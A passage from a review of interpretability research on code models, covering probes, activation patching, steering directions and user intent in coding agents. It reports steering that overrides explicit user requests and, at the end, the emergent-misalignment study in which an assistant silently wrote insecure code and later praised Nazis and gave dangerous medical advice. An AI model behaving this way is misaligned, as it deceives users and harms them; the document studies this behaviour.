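The paper describes the errors as having universal structural signs. But a classifier trained on one language did much worse on the others, and the one trained on Python did worse on C++ than the best existing method. Most of what each classifier learned therefore seems specific to its language. The methods used for comparison relied on measures such as the model's confidence. None was a probe trained on the same labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the graphs were necessary.

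The labels are a bigger concern, because GPT-4o judged the lines and nobody ran the programs. Its instructions were to mark a line as wrong if it violated the task, then to mark every later line as wrong too. Late lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, whatever they contain. The graph indicates how late a line is, because it has more token positions and usually more active features as the program grows. The AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs got longer. The researchers take this as a strength of the method, but this confound could also produce it. A classifier that used only the line number would be a useful baseline.

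He and colleagues also describe an intervention on a binary search in which the model had written `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. They used the graph to find a feature that they interpreted as a preference for greedy matching. When they set it to zero, the model wrote `high = mid - 1`. The example is encouraging because the change repaired one specific mistake, which the general directions of Tahimic and Cheng and of Miglani and colleagues did not do reliably. But He and colleagues don't report how often such interventions fail or break correct code.

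### Passing tests and doing what the user wanted

Even a perfect correctness probe would predict only whether code passes its tests. If no test for `largest_even` uses a list without even numbers, the loop that returns `None` and the comprehension that crashes both get the label "correct", so the probe isn't trained to distinguish them. If a test contradicts the request, the program labelled "correct" may be the one the user didn't want.

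Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues acknowledge that tests are often incomplete, but their method for planting bugs has the same limitation. They discarded any edited program that still passed its tests, assuming it behaved like the original. An edit that changed only the behavior for the input 3, 7 would be missing from their data if no test covered that case. GPT-4o's labels in *CodeCircuit* don't depend on tests, but they still rely on guesses about what the user left unsaid.

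A researcher could check whether a correctness probe responds to what a particular user wants by reusing the two messages about months without even numbers. The first message calls such months normal, and the second calls them a sign of a corrupt file. After each message, she would place two finished versions of `largest_even`, one that returns `None` for such a month and one that raises an error. If the probe scores the `None` version higher after the first message and the error version higher after the second, it is using information about the user's situation. If it scores the same version higher both times, it may be responding only to the code.

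## Tracing what the model follows when description and code disagree

Suppose a function's comment says that it checks for even numbers, but the code checks for odd ones. If someone asks a model what the function returns for 4, the answer shows whether the model followed the comment or the code, but not where in the network the comment took effect. Activation patching can narrow down the location by changing one hidden state at a time.

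### Activation patching step by step

A researcher might start with this function, followed by a question about `compute(4)`:

```python
def compute(n):
    # True if n is even
    return n % 2 == 0
```

She makes a second prompt by changing "even" to "odd" in the comment. The code still returns `True` for 4, but the comment now implies `False`. The two words must take up the same number of tokens, so that every later token has the same position in both prompts. She then follows four steps:

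1. She runs the model on both prompts and stores the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. She picks one run as the source and the other as the destination. Here the source is the run with "odd".
3. She runs the destination prompt again, but replaces one hidden state with the stored one from the source, for example the state for the final `0` at layer 10. The later layers then compute as usual.
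4. She measures how far the answer has moved towards the source's answer.

For the last step she needs the margin, which is the model's score for `False` minus its score for `True`, before it converts scores to probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual way to normalise it:

recovery = (patched margin − destination margin) / (source margin − destination margin)

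Suppose the margin is 2 in the source run, −3 in the destination run and −0.5 after patching. The recovery is (−0.5 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 0.5, so patching this one hidden state moved the margin halfway from its destination value to its source value. But the margin is still negative, so the model would answer `True`, as it did before patching.

### Forty-five conflicts between cue and code

Abdelsalam and colleagues applied this method to their 45 triplets of short Python functions, using four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first measured what the models did without patching. Each model predicted the output of every function, then wrote three unit tests for it. The researchers counted a prediction or test as correct if it matched what the code does when it runs.

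| Model | Correct outputs: cue and code agree | Cue changed | Code changed | Correct assertions in tests: cue and code agree | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 89% | 44% | 42% | 81–82% | 50% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 64% | 44% | 90% | 71% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 33% | 33% | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36% | 33% | 83% | 63% | 53% |

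Across the eight comparisons, a conflict lowered the share of correct outputs by an average of 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading cue implied. Such answers made up as much as 49% of all answers for some combinations of model and conflict.

The way the researchers chose the functions guarantees part of this effect. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered correctly without the conflict but followed the misleading cue when the conflict was present. If every pair met that rule, at least a quarter of the answers had to go from right to wrong, which would lower the average by 25 points unless other answers improved. The 39.7-point drop therefore doesn't estimate how often comments mislead models in ordinary code.

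The unit tests used the same functions but had no such rule of their own. Between 18 and 42% of their assertions followed the misleading cue, and 9 to 23% matched neither the cue nor the code. Up to 15% were correct but used an input for which the cue and the code give the same result. For example, if a comment describes a function as returning the largest even number but the code returns the largest number of any kind, a test on 3, 5 and 8 passes without revealing the disagreement.

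### From the changed word to the last token

The researchers then patched each hidden state from the first changed token onwards. Patching in both directions made 720 runs for output prediction. For the unit tests, they gave the model one of its own tests, cut off at a point such as `assert compute(4) ==`, and measured which value it was more likely to produce next. The table shows the typical layer where patching worked best and the median recovery there.

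| Hidden state patched | Predicting output: layer | Recovery | Writing tests: layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed comment, name or code | about 2 | 1.01 | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Carrier tokens in the prompt | 10–11 | 0.52 | 8–10 | 0.54 |
| Carrier tokens in the test so far | not applicable | not applicable | 11–13 | 0.54 |
| Last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 | final layer | 1.00 |

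Carrier tokens are tokens between the change and the answer whose hidden states can noticeably shift the answer. There were few of them. When the models predicted outputs, the median run had one carrier token and the mean was 3.67.

The high recoveries at both ends follow largely from the method. The changed text is the only difference between the prompts, so replacing all of it before the first layer turns one run into the other and gives a recovery of exactly 1. Replacing the last token's state after the final layer also gives exactly 1, because the model computes its next token from that state alone. The carrier tokens are more informative, since the design doesn't determine their position or number. Their recovery of about 0.5 is somewhat inflated, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted a token as a carrier only if its recovery was at least 0.3, and they took the best layer for each.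 They report a similar pattern with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5.

One example shows what a carrier might do. Qwen was predicting the output of a function that returned `True`, but a changed comment implied `False`. Patching worked first at the word "odd" in the comment, then at the `0` in the code, and finally at the last token. The `0` was the same in both prompts, so its hidden state could differ only because it contained something from the comment. This suggests that the model mixes description and code before it answers, possibly while it is still processing the code.

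### When the comment is the better guide

For output prediction, it makes sense to count the code as correct, because the task is to predict what the code does. This is less obvious for unit tests. Suppose the comment says "even" but a programmer has mistakenly written `n % 2 == 1`. A model that follows the comment writes `assert compute(4) == True`, and this test fails. The study counts the assertion as wrong, but someone trying to find the bug would want this test. Some of the 18 to 42% of assertions that followed the cue might therefore have been what a user wanted. We can't tell how many from the study, because its functions weren't written for real users whose intent could be checked.

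The content of a comment can also influence the code a model writes next. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tested weaker models with comments written by stronger ones and varied their content. The comments helped only when they described a correct solution. A comment can therefore affect a model's code much as part of the request would, whether or not the user meant it to.

Larger and newer models also seem to scrutinise descriptions more than code. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) planted faults in the documentation or the code of 456 Java methods and told seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, not to favour either source by default. After subtracting false alarms on unaltered methods, the models detected 55 to 77% of faults in the documentation but only 14 to 43% of faults in the code. In Abdelsalam's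 unit tests, all four models likewise did worse when the code had changed than when the cue had. One possible reason is that a change to the code makes it conflict with every comment and name, whereas a change to one cue may leave others that still match the code.

When the code was wrong, none of the models reliably ranked it as the less trustworthy source. It is hard to call this a mistake, because when a comment and code disagree, a model often has little evidence of which one is out of date. The user's goal would often help to decide between them.

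### Testing whether the model changes source with the job

If a model represents what the user is trying to do, it should rely on different sources for different tasks. Nobody appears to have tested this inside a code model, but two studies come close.

In *Inside Out*, Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed (2025) gave three versions of Qwen2.5-32B the same Java code with ten different instructions, such as to summarise it, repair it or write tests. They trained classifiers to detect from the hidden states whether the code contained comments, then compared the classifiers' scores across tasks. Scores were most often highest for summarising and lowest for completing code. The task therefore affects how clearly the hidden states indicate comments, although each task had only one wording, which could also have affected the scores. The classifiers only detect whether comments are present, so they don't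 show whether the model would follow the comment or the code when the two disagree.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides the better template, though it is not about programming. The researchers gave models a false statement, such as that the capital of France is London, and asked for the capital. They instructed the model either to use the statement or to ignore it. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, so any difference between the runs came from that instruction.

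In a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for this task, patching the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last token switched the answer between London and Paris. The answers appeared only in later layers, with layer 24 important for both. This suggests that the model first selects which source to use and then retrieves the answer. A single direction at layer 16 could also replace the instruction. Setting the hidden state's value along this direction gave the right answer for both sources in 83% of cases, compared with 95% when the prompt contained the instruction. The same direction worked in 73% of cases in the version without fine-tuning.

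A version for code could leave the instruction about sources unstated and change only the job:

- "I'm about to refactor this function. Write a test for it first."
- "I'm about to repair this function. Write a test for it first."

Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does, so a test written beforehand should record the code's current behaviour. Before a repair, the test should check what the function was supposed to do, and the comment is the best available evidence of that. The researcher would pair both requests for a test with functions whose comment and code disagree, and end every prompt with `assert compute(4) ==`.

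First she would check that the job changes the unpatched answers. If it doesn't, the model has a fixed preference for one source and there is no switch to look for. If it does, she could copy the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, between two prompts chosen so that their answers are the same:

| Prompt | Job | Comment implies | Code returns | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Repair | `True` | `False` | `True` |
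| Destination | Refactor | `False` | `True` | `True` |

If the patch copies only the answer, the destination's answer stays `True`. If it copies the choice to follow the comment, the answer becomes `False`, because the destination's comment implies `False`. As a control, she would change "repair" to "refactor" in the source prompt and patch again. A patch that copies only the choice between comment and code should now leave the answer at `True`, while one that copies the answer should change it to `False`.

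A positive result would show that the model uses the job to decide what counts as evidence of the wanted behaviour. That is closer to intent than anything in the study of semantic conflicts. Still, a particular user repairing a function might know that its comment is out of date. The researcher could add that to the request and check whether the model then follows the code instead of the comment.

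### Objections to patching and the replies

Recovery is a ratio, so it can be high even when a patch barely changes the margin. If the source and destination margins differ by only 0.02, a patch that moves the margin by 0.01 has a recovery of 0.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues guard against this by requiring a difference of at least 0.1, and they repeated the analysis with limits of 0.05 and 0.25. Even a difference of 0.1 is small, since it would raise the probability of one of two equally likely answers from 50% to only 52.5%. The model might also give the same answer to both prompts, because the method requires only that the margins differ. Reporting the raw change and the share of answers that flipped, alongside the recovery, would solve most of this problem.

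A second objection is that the results depend on which prompts the researcher compares. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language. Similarly, comparing a prompt that says "even" with one that says "odd" does not locate components that do the same work for both, such as those that process the remainder operation.

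Patching results also depend on how the researcher alters the prompt. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the subject of a factual statement in GPT-2 XL, patching seemed to show that the facts depended heavily on the layers around layer 16. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, this apparent dependence largely disappeared. They recommend replacing tokens and measuring differences in scores, as Abdelsalam and colleagues later did for code. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for reviewing such studies, which includes repeating some patches with other measures, random seeds and sets of prompts. These steps show how far a conclusion extends, though it still depends on the comparison. Varying both the cue and the code, as the study of conflicts did, is a good start.

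Patching one state at a time can also miss states that work together. If the answer changes only when two carrier tokens both contain the comment's information, patching either one alone may do nothing. If either token is enough by itself, copying the information into one changes the answer, but removing it from one doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish states that are sufficient to restore a behaviour from those that are necessary to maintain it. They suggest patching many components at once to confirm a proposed explanation, but Abdelsalam's carriers have passed only tests that patch them individually.

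The most technical objection concerns patching a single direction instead of a whole hidden state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" that can result. In a simplified example, a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for "even" and −1 for "odd", but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but setting it to 1 would make the model write a program for even numbers. The source state is (1, 0) and the destination state is (−1, 0).

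Patching the whole state gives (1, 0), and the program doesn't change, because the second number is still 0. If the researcher instead patches only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), she has to add (1, 1) to the destination state to match the source along that direction, which gives (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the program changes. She would conclude that the model uses this direction to represent "even", although the second number never carries that information in ordinary runs.

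Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The dispute matters less for the study of semantic conflicts, which patched whole hidden states, than for the direction that Minder and colleagues found at layer 16. One result supports their finding: patching entire attention outputs also switched the answer, which would not happen in the simplified example. A researcher who finds a direction for user intent should run the same check.

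Finally, patching shows where information passes but not what the model does with it. At the last token, for example, a hidden state from the "odd" prompt could contain the idea that the function checks for odd numbers, or just the answer `False`. Both would give the same recovery on `compute(4)`. To tell them apart, the researcher can copy the state into a prompt that asks about `compute(3)` and in which both the comment and the code check for even numbers. The idea of odd numbers should change the answer to `True`, while a copied answer would leave it at `False`.

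Researchers can make this approach systematic by writing down a candidate algorithm, changing a variable in it, and checking whether the matching change to the network has the same effect on the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that the space of possible algorithms is vast and that earlier work tested only a few candidates proposed by hand. Even if one candidate matches well, another might fit equally well. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen component, can rule out some candidates. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest using it next to find which components carry the comment's information from the changed word to the carrier tokens and on to the answer.

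## Changing the program by steering hidden states

Steering is more selective than patching a whole hidden state, because it changes the state along only one direction. If a researcher has a direction that separates requests for odd numbers from requests for even ones, she can add it while the model writes `largest_even` and check whether the program now returns 5 for the list 3, 8, 5, 2. Researchers have steered code models towards particular data types, languages and libraries, but no published study appears to have run this test.

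### Building a direction

The basic intervention is

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

where α is the strength. Researchers usually add the direction to every token, at one layer or a few.

The most common steering direction is a difference of averages. In the earlier two-number example, the crossed set of requests gave (0, 2) as the direction from "odd" to "even". Adding it to the state for an odd request in Rust, (−3, −1), gives (−3, 1), the state for an even request in Rust. The confounded set gave (6, 2), and adding that instead gives (3, 1), the state for an even request in Python. Both the program's task and its language would then change, and a researcher who checked only the returned number would miss the change in language.

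Averaging also removes whatever differs between the examples. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) had trouble steering models to end with a specific sentence, probably because each example asked for a different one. Suppose a researcher averages over requests to return `None`, return −1 or raise an error when a list has no even numbers. The steered model might write a program that handles that case, but not in the way the user asked.

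A probe's weights can also serve as the steering direction. Some of the weights may only cancel noise, so adding them to the hidden state can produce a state that no request would produce. The program may then stay the same or change in unrelated ways. Neither probe weights nor a difference of averages is always better. Kwon's steering worked with probe weights after a difference of averages had failed at another layer.

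With a sparse autoencoder, the direction is the one that a chosen feature adds to the reconstruction. *ActivationReasoning* (2025) scales it to the length of the current hidden state. Leaving out an extra weighting term, the formula is

new hidden state = h + α × ‖h‖ × feature direction / ‖feature direction‖

so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth as long as the hidden state. The main risk is that the feature's name is wrong. Tahimic and Cheng's feature for incorrect code, for example, made the model repeat the digit 8.

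### Choosing the layer and the strength

Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, tried steering at every layer on half of their prompts and kept the layer that produced the most programs in the target language or library. This rule doesn't penalize broken code. Stolfo and colleagues also checked perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a language model, to avoid layers where steering makes the output incoherent.

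A fixed strength is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues instead calculated it for each hidden state, using a direction of length 1:

α = average projection for prompts with the instruction − current projection

If prompts with the instruction average 4 along the direction, α is 3 when the current state is at 1 and 0.5 when it is at 3.5.

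Steering that is too strong is easy to recognise in code. When Rahman and colleagues steered CodeGemma-7B between the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn, raising the steering strength α from 1 to 4.5 made more programs use the target library, but beyond a moderate strength the programs became repetitive or incomplete. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this "oversteering" and attributes it partly to using the same settings throughout generation.

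### Correcting mistaken types

The most careful steering experiment on code concerns data types. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) removed one type annotation from a program and asked a model to fill it in. In `def largest_even(numbers: ___)`, for example, the answer might be `list[int]`. The experiment used five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and two languages, Python and TypeScript, that let programmers mix typed and untyped code.

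They started with real programs for which the model predicted the right type. Then they made random edits that left the program's behaviour and the right answer unchanged, and stopped when the model made a mistake. There were four kinds of edit:

- renaming a variable
- deleting another type annotation
- renaming a type that the programmer had defined
- giving a built-in type a new name

In one Python program of about 70 lines, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's prediction from the correct `dict` to a made-up `Repository`.

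Each original program and its edited version form a pair. Lucchetti and Guha took the hidden states at the last token before the missing type and averaged the difference over hundreds of pairs:

direction = average of (state for the original program − state for the edited program)

They then added this direction to the hidden states for 100 other edited programs that the model had got wrong. Steering worked best over five adjacent layers, somewhat past the middle of the model. On TypeScript programs with all four kinds of edit, it corrected 50 to 60% of the mistakes, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. Results for Python were similar.

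The direction evidently does more than promote one common type. No type was the correct answer for more than four of the 100 programs, so always predicting the same type would correct at most 4%. Random directions did much worse than the computed one. Steering also almost always corrected more mistakes than putting two worked examples of edited programs in the prompt.

A direction computed from TypeScript corrected nearly as many Python mistakes as one computed from Python, and vice versa. Gorgone and Carcassi's probes transferred poorly to plain Python, but they had to identify which type a function returned, while Lucchetti and Guha's direction only has to help the model find the type, whichever it is.

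Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which unusual code fails to activate. If so, this is another case where a model has the information it needs but doesn't use it. But the original programs came from public code that most of the models had trained on. The direction may work partly by making an edited program look familiar again, which would help the model recall the type from training. This could also explain the transfer between languages, because the researchers made the same kinds of edit in both. Repeating the experiment on programs written after the models were trained would help separate the two explanations.

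Every test program also started with a wrong prediction, so accuracy could only rise from zero, and the experiment doesn't show how many correct predictions the same steering direction would make wrong. This matters because Tahimic and Cheng's correctness steering broke more programs than it fixed.

Steering was less effective when the model's original answer was imprecise rather than wrong. For example, TypeScript's `any` accepts every value, so it rarely causes a type error, but it gives the reader little information. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer predictions where more of the original answers passed the type checker (a correlation of −0.69). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that their steering direction enables type prediction but doesn't control how precise the type is. Programmers partly decide how precise a type should be, so this part of the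 experiment is the closest to user intent.

### Changing the language or library

Rahman and colleagues steered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters between Python and C++ and between four pairs of libraries. Without steering, prompts that named no language or library mostly produced common choices, such as Python and the numerical library NumPy. Adding a direction to the hidden states shifted the output towards the target in all three models. The shift was often nearly complete in CodeGemma and weakest in Llama 3.1. Common targets were easier to reach than rare ones, such as CuPy, which resembles NumPy but runs on graphics processors.

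The directions often worked even when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. A direction that can make a model write C++ for someone who asked for Python does influence the output, but it works against the request. Kwon's direction for recognition likewise overrode requests for blunt criticism.

Another language model labelled each output by language or library, but the researchers didn't test whether the programs worked, so the study doesn't show whether the steered programs still did what the user asked. A request for the largest even number might have produced correct C++, C++ that crashes, or C++ that solves another problem, and all three would count as successes. The Python and C++ problems came from MultiPL-E, a benchmark with unit tests that could be used to check the programs. Because the researchers removed the function signatures to hide the language, they would first have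 to restore the function names that the tests call.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models towards C++ on LeetCode programming problems. The average score across the models was 57.0 out of 100 with a fixed steering strength and 62.5 when the strength depended on the hidden state. The score was meant to reflect whether the answer was correct for the target task, not only whether it was in C++. But it came from a judge model or exact matching, not from running the programs. A single score also can't distinguish a good program in the wrong language from a faulty one in C++.

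Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, first tried to control the programming language of generated scientific code by changing the neuron weight most associated with a C++ token. This did not work reliably across prompt styles and model sizes. They then developed a method that adapts the steering direction to each prompt, and report a 61.5% improvement in a probe's classification accuracy over an existing method. The probe identifies the programming language from hidden states, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a generated program still does its task.

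Steering can change how a model expresses a program, but there is little evidence that the program still does the same thing afterwards. The clearest evidence comes from a much smaller change, in which Wu and colleagues changed `range(n)` to the equivalent `range(0, n)`.

### Steering towards an explicit instruction

Unlike the work on languages, Stolfo and colleagues scored instruction-following separately from answer quality, though they did not study programming. They compared hidden states for a request with and without an added instruction, such as to answer in JSON, a structured data format that programs can read. They then used a script to check whether the output followed the instruction, and GPT-4o to rate how well it answered the original request, without showing GPT-4o the added instruction.

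When the prompt omitted the instruction, steering raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30%, averaged over four models of up to 9 billion parameters. When the prompt included the instruction, compliance was already between 60 and 90%, and steering clearly helped two of the four models. Answers to the original request usually became slightly worse, about as much as when the researchers added the instruction in words, though a few turned into nonsense or repetition. For code, a researcher could replace GPT-4o with tests of the program's behaviour, which would show more directly whether changing the format had made the program worse at its task.

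Steering with a direction computed from prompts that said not to use a word unexpectedly made the model more likely to use it, because the prompts had mentioned the word. Subtracting the direction for including the word worked better. A direction computed from requests to "never return `None`" might therefore lead to more code that returns `None`, which would be an example of Chalmers's distinction between a concept and a proposition.

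### Directions that predict but do not control

In many experiments, a direction predicts a property well, but adding it to the hidden states doesn't produce the property. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) is one of the most thorough attempts to address this problem. It studies a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times.

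The model solved logic puzzles, and a probe read the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set of puzzles, between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it wasn't only detecting how hard each puzzle was.

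Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including probe weights, a difference of averages and three small trained networks. None consistently made the model solve more puzzles, although the interventions did change the text it wrote. One network raised the success rate during its own training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. The tests were small, and the probe-based directions came from earlier probes, not the one that scored 0.758.

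One explanation for such failures is that the probe reads a correlate. In Kirin's data, it may have detected that the model was about to commit to an answer early. The wrong answer came earlier in the text than the correct one in 78% of the pairs from the second set, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. Making a model commit later wouldn't necessarily improve its reasoning, just as delaying a `return` statement wouldn't correct the condition above it.

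Steering may also be applied at the wrong layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to predict where steering would work. It applied the model's output matrix to the hidden states at each layer and measured how often the right next token ranked first. It then compared this accuracy with how much steering could change the probability of a target token, across 24 pairs of concepts and five models. Concepts with higher peak accuracy were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

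Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a small neural network can't extract the concept from a layer, there is nothing there to steer. If the network can extract it but the model's output matrix can't, steering with a difference of averages usually fails. If both can, steering usually works. In Gemma-2-2B, all five kinds of fact he examined fell into the second case at layer 15 of 26, and steering had no effect in the middle of the model but worked at later layers. Kwon's results on one Qwen model show a similar lag between probing and steering.

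This is a useful way to choose a layer for one-word answers, but the measurements are partly biased towards the conclusion, because the logit lens measures whether a hidden state points towards the right token and the steering test measures whether a direction raises a token's probability. Both scores also tend to rise with depth, and adjusting for depth reduced their correlation from 0.78 to 0.51 in the five main groups. Steering at a late layer may make the word `None` more likely without changing the model's understanding of what the function should return.

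Concepts involving parity (whether a number is even or odd) were among those Billa could hardly steer. Their logit-lens accuracy was below 5%, and steering typically changed the target's probability by less than one percentage point. Steering may therefore also work poorly in the `largest_even` experiment, although completing a statement about parity is a different problem from writing code that checks it.

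A property may also depend on several directions, or on different ones in different contexts. Billa describes concepts in his middle category as nonlinearly encoded, but his comparison can't establish this, because a concept could be encoded linearly along a direction that the output matrix doesn't use. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use nonlinear classifiers to find a direction at every layer, and report steering some concepts that earlier methods could not. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) replaces the single direction with a subspace and uses cross-validation to choose its number of dimensions.

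Patching can help decide between these explanations. Suppose adding a direction at layer 15 does nothing. If patching the whole hidden state there changes the program, the layer contains usable information and the problem is the direction, which either tracks a correlate or captures only part of the property. If patching fails at layer 15 but works at layer 20, the problem is more likely the layer. If patching fails at every layer, the model may be using information from earlier tokens instead, as most of Ma and Rui's models did with rhymes.

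A direction can also control behaviour without representing it. Hsu and colleagues trained a small function to set the steering strength from each hidden state, then used it with random directions. On six of 11 tasks, including LeetCode, random directions were competitive with directions chosen to represent the concept. The function had thousands of adjustable numbers at each layer, so much of what it learned could be in how the strength changes rather than in the direction. Successful steering therefore does not by itself show that a direction represents the property it is named after.

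### What would count as control over the task

If a researcher computes a direction from "even" to "odd" using Python prompts, it should also work on Rust prompts with new wording, as a probe should. The steered program should still return the *largest* matching number, not just any odd one, so she should run every program on the tests for both tasks. Suppose that, of 100 programs that passed the "even" tests without steering, 60 now pass only the "odd" tests, 25 still pass only the "even" tests and 15 pass neither. If she reported only the 60, readers wouldn't know that steering broke 15 programs.

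Removing the direction from ordinary runs should also suppress the behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) requires this of any direction that reliably controls a behaviour. If the model still writes the program for odd numbers after the removal, it has another way to represent or carry out the task. Random directions need the same search over layers and strengths, because a search can find an effective setting by luck.

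Even a direction that passes these tests might only promote the token `!=`. To check, the researcher could give the model the start of a line in which the same task needs opposite tokens:

| Code so far | Continuation for "even" | Continuation for "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| `keep = n % 2` | `== 0` | `!= 0` |
| `skip = n % 2` | `!= 0` | `== 0` |

After confirming that the unsteered model follows this pattern, she would steer towards "odd". A direction that controls the task should make `!= 0` more likely on the first line and `== 0` more likely on the second. A direction that only promotes a token would make the same comparison more likely on both lines.

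Using such a direction to help users also requires checking that its effect matches what each user asked for. For instance, a direction meant to strengthen "return `None` if there are no even numbers" should repair programs for people who asked for `None` without changing programs for people who asked for an error.

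## Looking for user intent in coding agents

Most of the experiments so far end after the model's first reply. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, run commands and tests, and edit code. It continues from the results, and the user occasionally intervenes. What the user wants may change during the task, and the agent can do more damage than a wrong function would.

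### Requests that appear during the work

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) analysed 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. To replay each session with a new agent and a simulated user, they needed to know what the real user had wanted and when. They had Claude Opus 5.5 list the outcomes or information each user wanted, which they call intents. The list also gave the criteria for satisfying each intent and any conditions that had led the user to raise or drop it.

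The median session had six user messages, five intents and ten criteria. Of the 491 intents, 291 had a condition for raising them. Most conditions only required the agent to satisfy another intent first. Others depended on a situation such as a failing test, or on something the user had learned from the agent.

In one session, a developer wanted a command to print its help text when run without the proper flag. The agent started editing, but the developer rejected the edit and told it to create a new branch first. After the change, the developer asked for a review. The code was approved with a suggestion to add a short hint explaining why the help text appears, and the developer asked for the hint if it was a small change.

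The developer may have wanted the branch from the start without saying so, and a probe on the opening request could in principle detect the model's prediction of that. But the developer asked for the hint only after the review. In one replay of this session, the new agent suggested a similar message in its review, and the simulated user asked for it. In another replay, the same agent didn't suggest it, and the simulated user never asked. Both replays began with the same request and files, so no probe on the opening request could predict which one would include the extra request.

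The data are less informative about how often users change their minds. Only six intents had a condition for dropping them. This is an undercount because, when a user refined a request without learning anything new, the procedure kept one intent and recorded only the final requirements. For example, a user who asked for `None` and then decided on an error would appear to have wanted an error all along.

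The labels have other weaknesses. A model wrote them, and Kim and colleagues assume that users accepted whatever they did not object to. They also chose only sessions in which the user objected to at least one action, so these users may object more often than most. In a separate study, 16 developers read simulated replies based on their own sessions and said 49% sounded like them and 38% partly did.

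Handling later requests may also be a different skill from understanding the first one. When five models replayed 58 of the tasks, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks where no request depended on something that came up during the work, but fourth on the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked fourth on the first group and first on the second. Each model attempted each task only once, so the ranks could easily change, but they are a reason not to judge an agent by its first turn alone.

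### Following one requirement across turns

A researcher can still use probes on an agent if she reads the hidden states at several points. Suppose a user gives two conflicting instructions about what `largest_even` should do when a list has no even numbers, then says which one to follow:

| First message | Second message | Third message | What the user now wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return `None` | Raise an error | Keep the second version | An error |
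| Return `None` | Raise an error | Go back to the first version | `None` |
| Raise an error | Return `None` | Keep the second version | `None` |
| Raise an error | Return `None` | Go back to the first version | An error |

All four conversations mention both options. A probe that detects only the most recently mentioned option would be right half the time, and so would a probe that uses only the third message. To succeed, a probe needs information about how the messages combine.

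After the third message, the researcher would insert the same file contents and test results into every conversation and read the hidden state at the end of each turn. The agent shouldn't write any code during these turns, because otherwise the probe could detect the requirement from the code.

Even if the probe's accuracy falls as the session gets longer, the model may still have access to the requirement. It could use attention to retrieve the requirement from the user's messages when it starts writing, much as most of Ma and Rui's models went back to the rhyming word. The researcher would therefore also need to patch the hidden states of the three messages and check whether the finished program changes.

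The intent lists in *SWE-WhatIf* could provide labels for real sessions, since the simulator records after each turn which criteria the agent has met. But the judgment of whether a criterion has been met also comes from a language model.

### Insecure code with and without a request for it

The next experiments concern what a model learns from code that does not serve the person who asked for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original study, in which Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for help with Python tasks that the assistant always answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant did not mention them.

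The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. When they changed the prompts to resemble coding tasks, the rate rose to 65%. They called the behavior emergent misalignment because the training examples contained only flawed code. "Misaligned" here means broadly harmful or deceptive, which differs from its meaning in the Codex experiment.

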